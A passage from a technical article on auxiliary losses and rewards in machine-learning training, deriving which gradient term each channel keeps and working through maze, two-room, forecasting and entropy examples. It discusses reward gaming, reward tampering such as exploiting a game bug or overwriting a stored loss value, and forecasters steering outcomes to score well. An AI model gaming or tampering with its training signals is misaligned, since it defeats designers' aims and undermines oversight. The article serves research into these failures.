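# Auxiliary losses and auxiliary rewards: when a training signal gives a learner a reason to game it

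## Two ways to add a signal to training

An auxiliary signal is any quantity that a designer adds to the training of a machine-learning system beside its main objective, such as the error of a prediction, a bonus for varied behaviour, or the score of a cheating detector. The designer can add it as a loss or as a reward. An auxiliary loss changes the system's internal numbers directly, by differentiation, while an auxiliary reward makes the behaviour that preceded a high score more likely to recur. The choice matters even when the same code computes the number in both cases. A learner that can raise a reward through its behaviour may learn to do so in ways the designer never intended, while a loss has different weaknesses.

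### Parameters, losses and rewards

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written $\theta$. Training adjusts these parameters. In supervised learning, the simplest case, the designer supplies inputs with correct answers and a loss, which is a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with a small change in each parameter. The training algorithm moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with fresh examples.

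In reinforcement learning, the agent has no correct answers to copy. It receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A designer can seldom compute derivatives through an environment such as a game or a street, and policy-gradient methods don't require them. These methods let the agent act, record what happened, and raise the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. Any number can serve as the reward, whether it comes from a game's score, a human rater or another program, because the method doesn't need the reward's derivative.

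Policy-gradient software nevertheless computes a quantity called "loss", and OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its Spinning Up course, warns beginners not to read it as an ordinary loss. An ordinary loss is computed on data that don't depend on the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the current policy generates the data, so changing the parameters also changes what the agent will see next. This "loss" also doesn't measure performance, since it can fall towards minus infinity on one batch of experience while the agent's return collapses.

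### One trunk, several heads

Most agents of this kind use a single network for several jobs. The early layers, often called the trunk, turn a raw observation into a more useful internal description called the shared representation. Small output modules called heads take this representation as input. One head produces the policy. Another, the value head, usually estimates the return still to come, which helps separate good actions from lucky ones in policy-gradient training. *Work in Progress* (Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal, 2020) describes an agent for the 3D game engine VizDoom in which image-processing layers and a memory layer feed the policy head, the value head and a third, auxiliary head. The paper defines an auxiliary task as one whose only purpose is to help shape the representation by supplying extra gradients. The agent never uses the third head's output to choose actions.

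During training, gradients from every head flow back into the trunk and add up there, unless the designer blocks one with a stop-gradient, which passes a value forward but treats it as a constant during differentiation. An auxiliary loss can therefore change an agent's behavior without directly updating the policy head, because it changes the features the policy head takes as input.

### The same error as a loss and as a reward

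One example is an agent in a maze of nine rooms. It sees the maze through a camera and can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal in the furthest room and 0 otherwise. We give it an extra head that predicts the next camera image from the current features and the chosen action, and we call the squared error of that prediction $e_t$.

Used as a loss, the error joins the quantity that the algorithm differentiates:

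$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \sum_t e_t$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer sets. The update adjusts the prediction head and the trunk so that predictions come out closer on the images the agent happened to record. It takes those images as given. Nothing in the auxiliary term registers that the agent could have gone somewhere easier to predict.

Used as a reward, the same error joins the number that the environment hands back:

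$$r_t' = r_t + \beta e_t$$

The update now treats $e_t$ as a plain number and raises the probability of the actions that came before large errors, so the agent spends more time where its predictions fail. If the designer flips the sign to reward accuracy instead, the agent can get a high reward by facing a blank wall.

The two uses often occur together. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) defined curiosity as an agent's error in predicting the consequences of its own actions, and rewarded the agent for that error. In the larger follow-up, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the error is a loss for the predictor, which is trained to reduce it, and a reward for the policy, which is trained to find places where the error is still high.

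A signal acts as a loss if the algorithm differentiates the signal itself, and as a reward if the algorithm only uses its value to weight past actions. The signal's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. For example, Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal list an entropy term, which keeps a policy from settling too early on a few actions, among the components of their loss, but also describe it as a bonus for which the policy is rewarded.

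### Why designers add signals at all

The usual reason for adding a signal is that reward is scarce. The nine-room maze comes from an experiment by Burda and colleagues. With the goal reward alone, their agent never found the goal, so training had nothing to reinforce. When they added prediction error as a second reward, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

Auxiliary losses address the same scarcity by improving the network's representation. Machado explains in slides for a University of Alberta course that a reward takes only a few bits to encode, while an observation contains much more information. He adds that a network that has to predict more of the world learns a more comprehensive description of it. In the maze, the network has an image to predict at every step, including the thousands of steps that yield no reward.

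Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) made this case early in *Loss is its own Reward*, at about the same time as the better-known UNREAL agent, which also used auxiliary tasks. They first destroyed the policy and value outputs of a trained Atari agent and kept the rest of the network. When retrained, the agent recovered its skill far faster than it had first learned it, which suggests that much of the original training had gone into learning features. They then attached extra heads to the trunk. One classified rewards as positive, zero or negative; another identified a corrupted frame in a short history; a third inferred which actions the agent had taken between frames. Pre-training on all three tasks, with data from an agent acting at random, improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.7 over the first 10 million updates of reinforcement learning and 1.3 over the full 60 million. Final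 scores on six games were 99 to 111 per cent of the baseline.

Single tasks were less dependable. Pre-training on corrupted frames alone left the agent's Breakout score at 37 per cent of the baseline. On Pong, every auxiliary loss worked better when added during reinforcement learning than when used for pre-training, which Shelhamer and colleagues credit to the losses following the policy as its experience changed. The weight on the loss also matters. When Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal cut the experience sequences in each update from 128 steps to 8, their plain agent stopped learning, and adding an auxiliary loss restored its performance. But that result used the best weight from a search, and on the task where they plotted this effect, performance fell when the weight was too high or too low.

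Shelhamer and colleagues also noted that their losses could serve as rewards. An agent rewarded for its own prediction error would seek out what it had not yet learned, learn it and move on. They cautioned that it might be crucial to reward progress in learning rather than the size of the error.

### Gaming, tampering and side effects

Burda and colleagues later confirmed this concern in an experiment. They put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. A random picture stays unpredictable however long the predictor trains, so the television kept producing prediction error. It slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

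This is *gaming*, in which the measured signal improves but the thing it was meant to measure does not. The designer wanted exploration but rewarded surprise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal criterion for the related term "reward hacking". A stand-in reward is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. Gaming is a looser notion, since it also covers an agent that collects the stand-in reward and gets no better or worse at the task.

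*Tampering* is gaming by changing the process that produces the signal, such as the reward function or the data that train it. An agent that rewrote its error calculation would be tampering, whereas the agent at the television only finds a place where the calculation gives high numbers. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent might use it to set its own score. They draw the boundary differently, and exclude gaming from what they call reward tampering. Treating tampering as a kind of gaming is convenient when asking which channel rewards it, but a defence against tampering may not stop an agent from watching the television.

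A *side effect* is a change in the signal's source that the update causes but does not credit. Suppose the maze agent's prediction error enters only as a loss. Training changes the trunk, the policy shifts a little, and the agent drifts into plainer rooms, where prediction is easy. The error falls, but no part of the update reinforced the drift for lowering it. Such an effect may still be large or harmful. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the same distinction for systems that influence people: removing an incentive to change someone's preferences does not prevent the change, and often it shouldn't, since people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

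### What an incentive is

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when some behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance, and *revealed* when the learner would come to adopt that behaviour at above-chance rates given enough capacity and training. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could do better by driving away readers it finds hard to predict. That incentive is present, but it stays hidden from an algorithm that never connects its recommendations with who returns the next day. The concept of a revealed incentive is the useful one for choosing between channels. A training set-up reveals an incentive to influence a signal when its update credits the learner for that influence.

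In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues, mainly for policy-gradient training, against reading "reward" as something the trained system wants. On his account, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, which mostly concerned rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates to its network, but this gives it no reason to seize the button.

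Turner argues that even if training selects for systems that get high reward, those systems need not pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He says that a similar lesson holds for losses.

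Turner's argument doesn't refute the narrower claim. If the agent at the television sometimes presses the channel button and large errors follow, the update makes pressing more likely, whether or not the agent has a concept of prediction error or wants it. Turner accepts that an agent might hit its reward button by accident while exploring, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it does. But the update can only strengthen behaviour the agent has tried, so the narrower claim doesn't tell us what the trained system will do in new situations.

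Whether training can also produce systems that pursue reward as such is an empirical question. Turner's essay set aside the case that now matters most, a language model that has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The gap between the two copies' behaviour shows how far it follows the preference attributed to the grader. This gap trended upward over the run,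 while the gaps stayed comparatively flat when the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader.

That is evidence against assuming that reward-directed behaviour will be rare. It doesn't refute Turner, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. The evidence also comes from a single training run. However that dispute is resolved, an incentive in the update is a property of the training set-up.

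### The rule of thumb

The maze example fits a common rule of thumb that losses are safe and rewards can be gamed. Prediction error draws the agent to the television when used as a reward, but only improves predictions of whatever the agent saw when used as a loss. Both parts of the rule still need testing. A reward that can be gamed won't necessarily be gamed often. In the same study as the television, agents driven by curiosity alone outscored a random player in 70 to 75 per cent of Atari games, depending on the features they used.

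The half about losses is riskier to rely on. Krueger and colleagues set a prediction problem in which a deliberately bad guess now makes later targets easier. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. When an outer loop periodically copied the better-scoring learners over the worse ones, some learners began to exploit it, although the loss itself had not changed. A network can also game an auxiliary loss without acting on its environment. If the loss is the score of a detector that reads the network's activations, its gradient flows directly into the features the detector reads, so training can lower the score by changing those features without changing the conduct the detector was meant to catch.

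## Deriving what each channel reinforces

The rule of thumb about losses and rewards can be derived from the gradient of the average auxiliary signal. An agent's parameters affect the signal through how the network computes it and through which data the agent collects, so the gradient has two terms. An ordinary auxiliary loss uses the first term, and an ordinary auxiliary reward uses the second.

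### The gradient of an expected signal

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the auxiliary signal, where $z$ is the data on which the training algorithm computes it. In the maze, $z$ is the record of an episode and $L$ is the prediction error on that record. The parameters $\theta$ enter twice. They fix the error on a given record, because the prediction head is part of the network. They also fix how often each record turns up, because the policy is part of the network too. If $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of a record under the current parameters, the average signal is

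$$J(\theta) = \int L(z,\theta)\, p_\theta(z)\, dz$$

and the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \int \nabla L(z,\theta)\, p_\theta(z)\, dz + \int L(z,\theta)\, \nabla p_\theta(z)\, dz$$

The integral containing $\nabla L$ is already an average over records, so the agent can estimate it from the episodes it has. The integral containing $\nabla p_\theta$ becomes an average once we substitute $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$:

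$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[\nabla L] + \mathbb{E}[L\, \nabla \log p_\theta]$$

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula and extends it to any computation that mixes random draws with deterministic steps. We call $\mathbb{E}[\nabla L]$ the *loss term*. It gives the change in the signal when the data are held fixed. We call $\mathbb{E}[L\,\nabla\log p_\theta]$ the *data term*. It gives the effect of making some records more common and others rarer when the signal on each record is held fixed.

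The data term looks as if it needs derivatives of the environment, but it doesn't. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's part of the sum depends on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(z) = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Schulman and colleagues point out that this is why policy gradients work even when the environment or the reward is discontinuous. An action can't influence what came before it, so each action's term needs only the part of the signal that comes after it. The result is the policy-gradient update from the previous section, with a minus sign when the designer wants the signal to fall.

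### Which term each channel keeps

Automatic-differentiation software records the arithmetic that produced a number and applies the chain rule backwards through it. It treats a recorded episode as a set of constants. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) makes this an explicit convention by setting the gradient of any sampling operation to zero. Adding $\lambda L$ to the quantity being differentiated therefore contributes $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla L]$ to the update. This contribution omits the data term, although the agent's behaviour may strongly affect the data.

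An auxiliary reward is a number that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and the algorithm never differentiates it, so the update has the data term without the loss term. Omitting the loss term changes nothing when the signal comes from outside the network, as with a human rater or a frozen copy of a detector, because $\nabla L$ is zero there anyway. But when the signal is the agent's own prediction error, the reward alone would leave the prediction head untrained, so designers also train the head with a loss.

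In curiosity-driven training, the predictor gets the loss term and the policy gets the data term with its sign reversed, which is closer to a two-player game than to minimising one quantity. If a designer instead penalised the error with equal weight in both channels, the two updates would add up to the full gradient. The agent would then lower its error in any way that worked, including by moving to places that are easier to predict. Some signals, such as the entropy term, depend directly on the policy's own probabilities, so they can give the policy a non-zero loss term in addition to the data term.

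A single differentiable expression can produce both terms. Schulman and colleagues call it a surrogate loss:

$$L_{\text{sur}} = \sum_w \hat{Q}_w \log p_\theta(w) + \sum_c c(\theta)$$

Here $w$ runs over the random draws, such as actions, and $\hat{Q}_w$ is the total cost that followed draw $w$ in the sample, treated as a constant when differentiating. The $c(\theta)$ are costs that depend differentiably on the parameters. Policy-gradient code minimises expressions of this kind. In that code, an auxiliary reward is part of $\hat{Q}_w$, while an auxiliary loss is one of the $c(\theta)$.

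The claim that a loss takes its data as given can fail when the data are a differentiable function of the parameters and some independent noise, as in a simulator that supplies derivatives or a learned model of the environment. The designer can then move $\theta$ out of the probability distribution and into the function, so that backpropagation runs through the data. Schulman and colleagues call the resulting gradient estimate a pathwise derivative and note that it tends to be less noisy than the log-probability estimate when both apply. A term that looks like an ordinary loss then includes the agent's influence on its data, which would otherwise appear in the data term. An auxiliary loss ignores that influence only if no differentiable path connects the parameters to the data.

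### A choice between two rooms

Suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms in each episode. The task reward is 0.8 in room A and 1.0 in room B, so the designer wants the agent to choose B. After the choice, a light in the room comes on with probability 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B. A prediction head receives the room as input and outputs the probability that the light will come on. Its error, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome.

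The best possible head reports 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B. Its average errors are

$$e_A = -0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325, \qquad e_B = -\ln 0.5 = 0.693$$

and no further training can reduce them, because what remains is the randomness of the lights.

Let a single parameter $\phi$ set the probability $\pi$ of choosing B through the logistic function, and suppose for now that the head has separate parameters. The average error is $(1-\pi)e_A + \pi e_B$, and its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is $\pi(1-\pi)(e_B - e_A)$. This derivative comes entirely from the data term, since neither $e_A$ nor $e_B$ depends on $\phi$.

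When the agent is equally likely to choose A or B, $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25, so the task reward pushes $\phi$ towards B with a gradient of $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. If the error enters as a loss, it adds nothing to this gradient, and the agent learns to prefer B. If the designer subtracts the error from the reward with weight 1, the penalty contributes $-0.25 \times 0.368 = -0.092$. The total gradient is then $-0.042$, so the agent learns to prefer A.

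| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Lowest average prediction error (nats) | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Value credited to the choice, error as a loss | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Value credited to the choice, error as a penalty of weight 1 | 0.475 | 0.307 |
| Value credited to the choice, error as a bonus of weight 1 | 1.125 | 1.693 |

The penalty makes the average error fall from 0.693 to 0.325 without making any prediction better. If the designer added the signal to improve the network's features, this is gaming, and the agent loses a fifth of the task reward. The agent's preference switches from B to A where $0.8 - 0.325w = 1.0 - 0.693w$, at a weight of about 0.54. Just below that weight, the agent still learns to choose B, but slowly, because B's lead is small. At weight 0.5 the lead is only 0.016, compared with 0.2 when there is no penalty.

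The switch may also come late in training. A head that starts by reporting 0.5 in both rooms has an error of 0.693 in each, so the penalty favours neither room at first. With weight 1, A overtakes B only when the head's report for A passes about 0.65. A designer who inspected the run early would see an agent moving towards B and might conclude the penalty was harmless.

A positive weight turns the penalty into a curiosity bonus. With weight 1, B's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.568. The agent makes the choice the designer wanted, but partly because a fair coin is unpredictable, which is also why the television in the maze attracted a curious agent. If we swap the task rewards so that A's is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, any weight above 0.54 makes the agent choose to watch the coin.

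Only the difference in error between the rooms affects the policy's expected update. Adding 5 to the error in both rooms would leave that update unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_\theta]$ is zero. Schulman and colleagues use the same fact to reduce noise by subtracting a baseline from the costs. A signal that takes the same value whatever the agent does therefore gives the agent nothing to game, even in the reward channel. If behaviour changes the length of an episode, though, a constant reward at every step adds up to a total that depends on behaviour.

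### The same split in supervised learning

The same two terms appear without any actions or rewards when a prediction changes what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and define the model's *performative risk* as its average loss on that distribution. They note that any such problem can be recast as reinforcement learning, though doing so loses some of the structure that makes it tractable.

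Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $q$ that a shop will run out of flour, and customers stock up when the forecast is high. The true probability of a shortage is then $P = 0.1 + 0.6q$. The forecaster's loss is the squared error $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 otherwise. On average this is

$$J(q) = P(1-q)^2 + (1-P)q^2 = 0.1 + 0.4q - 0.2q^2$$

The loss term, with $P$ held fixed, is $2(q - P) = 0.8q - 0.2$. The data term, which comes from the effect of $q$ on $P$, is $0.6(1-2q)$.

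Training that treats its data as fixed uses only the loss term, which is zero at $q = 0.25$. The forecast is then correct, since $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, and the average loss is 0.1875. A forecaster that starts at 0.9 and retrains fully on each new batch of outcomes announces 0.64, then 0.48, then 0.39, closing 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.25 each time.

The full gradient is $0.4 - 0.4q$, which is positive for every forecast below 1, so descent drives $q$ down to 0. The forecaster then predicts no shortages, shortages happen 10 per cent of the time, and the average loss is 0.1. The false forecast scores better than the honest one because it makes shortages rarer and outcomes easier to predict. The average loss is the sum of a part due to inaccuracy, $(q-P)^2$, and a part due to chance, $P(1-P)$. The honest forecast has 0 from inaccuracy and 0.1875 from chance, while the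 false one has 0.01 and 0.09.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe two ways to reduce performative risk: *learning*, which fits the data that the current model produces, and *steering*, which moves the data to where the loss is lower. Compared with the honest forecast, a report of 0 fits current conditions worse, which raises the loss from 0.1875 to 0.25, but steering then lowers it by 0.15, to 0.10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to market power, since a platform with more influence over its users can gain more from steering.

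Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces. They call it *performatively optimal* if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the data that the other model produces. The forecast of 0.25 is stable and the forecast of 0 is optimal. In general, neither property implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes.

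Steering can also push a forecast away from zero. Perdomo and colleagues consider a coin whose bias depends partly on a feature, with strength $\mu$, and partly on the prediction, with strength $\varepsilon$. The stable model has a slope of $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one a slope of $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the stable model predicts a 62.5 per cent chance of heads for one value of the feature, which matches the true probability. For the same value, the optimal model predicts 66.7 per cent when the true probability is 63.3 per cent. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin a little more biased and therefore easier to predict.

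Training with the loss term alone doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model when $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds how much the data respond to a change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ bounds how fast the loss gradient changes with the data. In the flour example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 2, so the condition holds. It fails in another of their examples, where the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. No forecast matches the outcome it produces, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

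They also bound the distance between stable and optimal models by a quantity proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the choice of term matters little when predictions barely affect the data. The bound can be loose. For the flour forecast it is 0.6, while the actual distance is 0.25.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, object to leaving out the data term. They argue that stable models miss the main aim of training, which is a low loss after deployment. In one of their examples, gradient descent on the loss term can settle only at a parameter value twice the optimal one. Their algorithm restores the data term. It assumes that the data distribution belongs to a known family and uses past deployments to estimate how the distribution changes with the model.

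The disagreement is about what the loss is for. If it measures a real cost to the designer, such as a bank's losses on loans, then ignoring the model's effect on customers means losing more money than necessary, although the customers may object to being steered. If the loss is meant to measure accuracy, the data term rewards a forecaster for changing the world to suit its forecast. Auxiliary prediction tasks are nearly always of the second kind. The designer wants better features, and lowering the error by moving to a room that is easier to predict doesn't produce them.

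### Honest forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Statisticians have long used *proper scoring rules*, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true beliefs. Squared error and the logarithmic error in the two rooms are both proper. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and a 1956 paper by McCarthy stated it explicitly.

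Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without it. They are motivated by the *oracle AI*, a proposed system that answers questions about the world but doesn't otherwise act in it. They call a forecast honest, or a fixed point, if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public.

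They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and some other report scores better. Under mild assumptions about how the world responds to the forecast, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This is because the loss term of the gradient is zero at an honest forecast, so the forecast can be optimal only if the data term is also zero there. In the flour example, that would require the honest forecast to be exactly 0.5.

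The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. With two outcomes and squared-error scoring, their bound limits the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability to half the slope of the world's response. For the flour forecaster, the bound is 0.3 and the actual error is 0.1. They also simulated 948 random linear worlds with five outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities, each treated as a vector, averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. These are toy worlds, and the authors treat the figures only as an initial estimate.

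One response is to look for a better scoring rule. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) confirms in a separate model that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues also find rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to the truth as desired, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the penalties for errors under these rules vary exponentially across the range of probabilities. A mistake near a probability of two thirds may be penalized vastly more than the same mistake near one half, and a model trained on such a score could forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule achieves arbitrary accuracy when the designer knows only a limit on the forecaster's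 influence.

Changing the update works better than changing the score. If training holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it improves the forecast, then repeats with the new probabilities, it can settle only on honest forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson presented this result in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* before it became part of the paper. Like an ordinary auxiliary loss, their procedure keeps the loss term and drops the data term.

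The same distinction separates two meanings of "no regret", a standard requirement that a learner do about as well in the long run as the best alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternative forecasts on the outcomes that the learner's own forecasts produced, and show that learners with no regret in this sense become accurate. An earlier definition scores each alternative on the outcomes it would have produced itself. Learners that meet that definition end up making the performatively optimal forecast, which may be inaccurate.

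Publishing an honest forecast can still do harm. In the bank-run example, readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of a newspaper's forecast, and forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run would each be accurate once published. If the newspaper trains on outcomes as though its forecasts did not affect them, a forecast that starts at 30 per cent drifts down to 10, while one that starts at 70 climbs to 90. Training does not inherently favour a run, but the bank may fail because of where the forecast started.

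### Partial agency

Ordinary supervised learning seems to leave score on the table, since a network that manipulated its data could get a lower total loss. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, gives an informal argument for why it usually doesn't learn to. Suppose a network answers one question and its answer makes a later question easier. With losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ and a later question $x_2$ that depends on the first answer, the gradient of the total is

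$$\nabla(\text{total}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L_1 + \nabla L_2 + L_2\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x_2)\big]$$

and training leaves out the last part. A slightly worse first answer that makes $x_2$ much easier counts only as a worse first answer. The low loss on $x_2$ strengthens whatever computation answered it well, whether or not that computation had anything to do with making it easy.

Demski calls this partial agency, because the learner optimises through one route of influence and ignores another. He also describes how manipulation could arise by chance, if the parts of the network that shift the data happen to benefit from the shift. He considers this fragile because other parts of the network could exploit the easy question without the disadvantage of having to create it, and would gradually displace the parts that created it. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it is designed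 to credit earlier actions for later results.

A commenter on the post traced partial agency to the assumption that data points are independent draws. Demski replied that independence is only the clearest case. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence of data, doesn't assume independence, and he argued that it wouldn't systematically learn to manipulate either. It judges hypotheses by how well they predict, without tracking which of them influenced the data. The two-term gradient supports his argument. Learning to manipulate depends on whether the update contains the data term, and an algorithm can lack that term even when its data points depend heavily on one another.

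Wei Dai raised a more serious objection. Training might produce a network that searches for ways to reach some goal, and that goal might be a low value in the memory location that stores the loss. Once capable enough, such a network could output a string that exploits a software flaw and overwrites the value. Another commenter found this unlikely, since training should favour goals that are simpler to represent than the contents of a memory cell. Dai answered that simpler goals would do slightly worse on sufficiently varied data, so enough training might favour the memory-cell goal instead.

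Demski accepted that his argument doesn't rule out such networks. The derivation doesn't either, because it covers only the update. His claim also applies only to learning rules that work as described. An outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiment can reintroduce the missing credit.

### Changes in behaviour that the loss doesn't credit

The two-room calculation assumed that the policy and the prediction head have separate parameters. In most agents they share a trunk, so an auxiliary loss can also change the policy.

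Suppose both heads read a single feature $h$ from the trunk, and the policy's parameter is $\phi = ch$, where $c$ is the policy head's weight on that feature. If the derivative of the prediction error with respect to $h$ is $g$, a training step of size $\eta$ on the auxiliary loss changes $h$ by $-\eta g$ and therefore changes $\phi$ by $-\eta c g$. The difference in error between the rooms, $e_B - e_A$, doesn't appear in this expression. The direction of the drift depends on how the policy head happens to use a feature that the auxiliary loss changes.

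With $\eta = 0.1$, $g = 0.5$ and $c = 2$, an agent at even odds moves to a 47.5 per cent chance of choosing B. Its average error falls by about 0.009 because it visits the predictable room more often. With $c = -2$ and the other values unchanged, its chance of choosing B rises to 52.5 per cent, which raises the average error by the same amount. The update can lower or raise the error depending on the sign of $c$, so a drift towards A is a side effect and not something the auxiliary loss reinforced.

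Such a drift can still be large. In the two rooms, the task reward keeps pushing the agent towards B, which tends to correct the drift. But designers often add auxiliary losses because reward is scarce, and an agent that has not yet found any reward has nothing to push it back. Because the data term is missing, the loss gives the agent no credit for seeking out predictable rooms, but this does not limit how far a shared trunk may carry the agent towards them.

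## Choosing a channel for common signals

A designer should want the data term for some signals and not for others. An agent that moves to a plainer room to lower its prediction error has defeated the purpose of the prediction task. A language model that drops an opening sentence because it tends to lead into nonsense has done what the designer hoped. Designers have used entropy, divergence from a reference model, prediction error and auxiliary control tasks both as losses and as rewards, with different consequences for each signal.

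### Entropy

The entropy of a policy in situation $s$ is $H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s)$. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and $\ln n$ if it chooses evenly among $n$ actions. A3C, a policy-gradient method from 2016, puts entropy in the loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) gives this term as $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))]$, where $\alpha$ is a weight. The software computes the entropy in each situation the agent visited and differentiates it, which makes the policy more random in those situations. Actions get no credit for leading to situations with more room for randomness.

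Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, puts entropy in the return:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The value of an action now includes all the entropy the agent will have afterwards, so the agent learns to seek places where it can act at random without losing much reward.

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Behind door A, a single lever gives a reward of 1.0. Behind door B, any of four levers gives a reward of 0.9. Whether entropy is added to the loss or to the return, the agent ends up choosing each door with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the door's value under that method and $\alpha$ is 0.1. With entropy in the loss, the values are 1.0 and 0.9, and the agent picks B 27 per cent of the time. With entropy in the return, the random choice of lever adds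 $0.1 \times \ln 4 = 0.139$ to B's value, raising it to 1.039, and the agent picks B 60 per cent of the time. With fifty levers behind door B, that figure rises to 95 per cent, while the figure with entropy in the loss stays at 27 per cent.

This may be what the designer wants, since an agent that prefers to have several workable options can cope better when one of them fails. But if the purpose was exploration, preferring fifty interchangeable levers is gaming, because the agent learns nothing from them. A panel of useless buttons lets the agent choose at random without losing reward. This differs from the noisy television that held the attention of Burda and colleagues' curious agents, because random pictures don't make an agent's own choices more random.

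An entropy term can also fail in the loss channel if it is computed from only the sampled action. For that action, $-\ln \pi(a\mid s)$ equals the entropy on average, so it works as a reward. But its gradient averages to zero, so differentiating it as a loss only adds noise. A3C avoids this by computing the entropy over all the actions. Penalties for moving away from a reference model can have the same problem, and many implementations of them have only the sampled action to work with.

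### Divergence from a reference model

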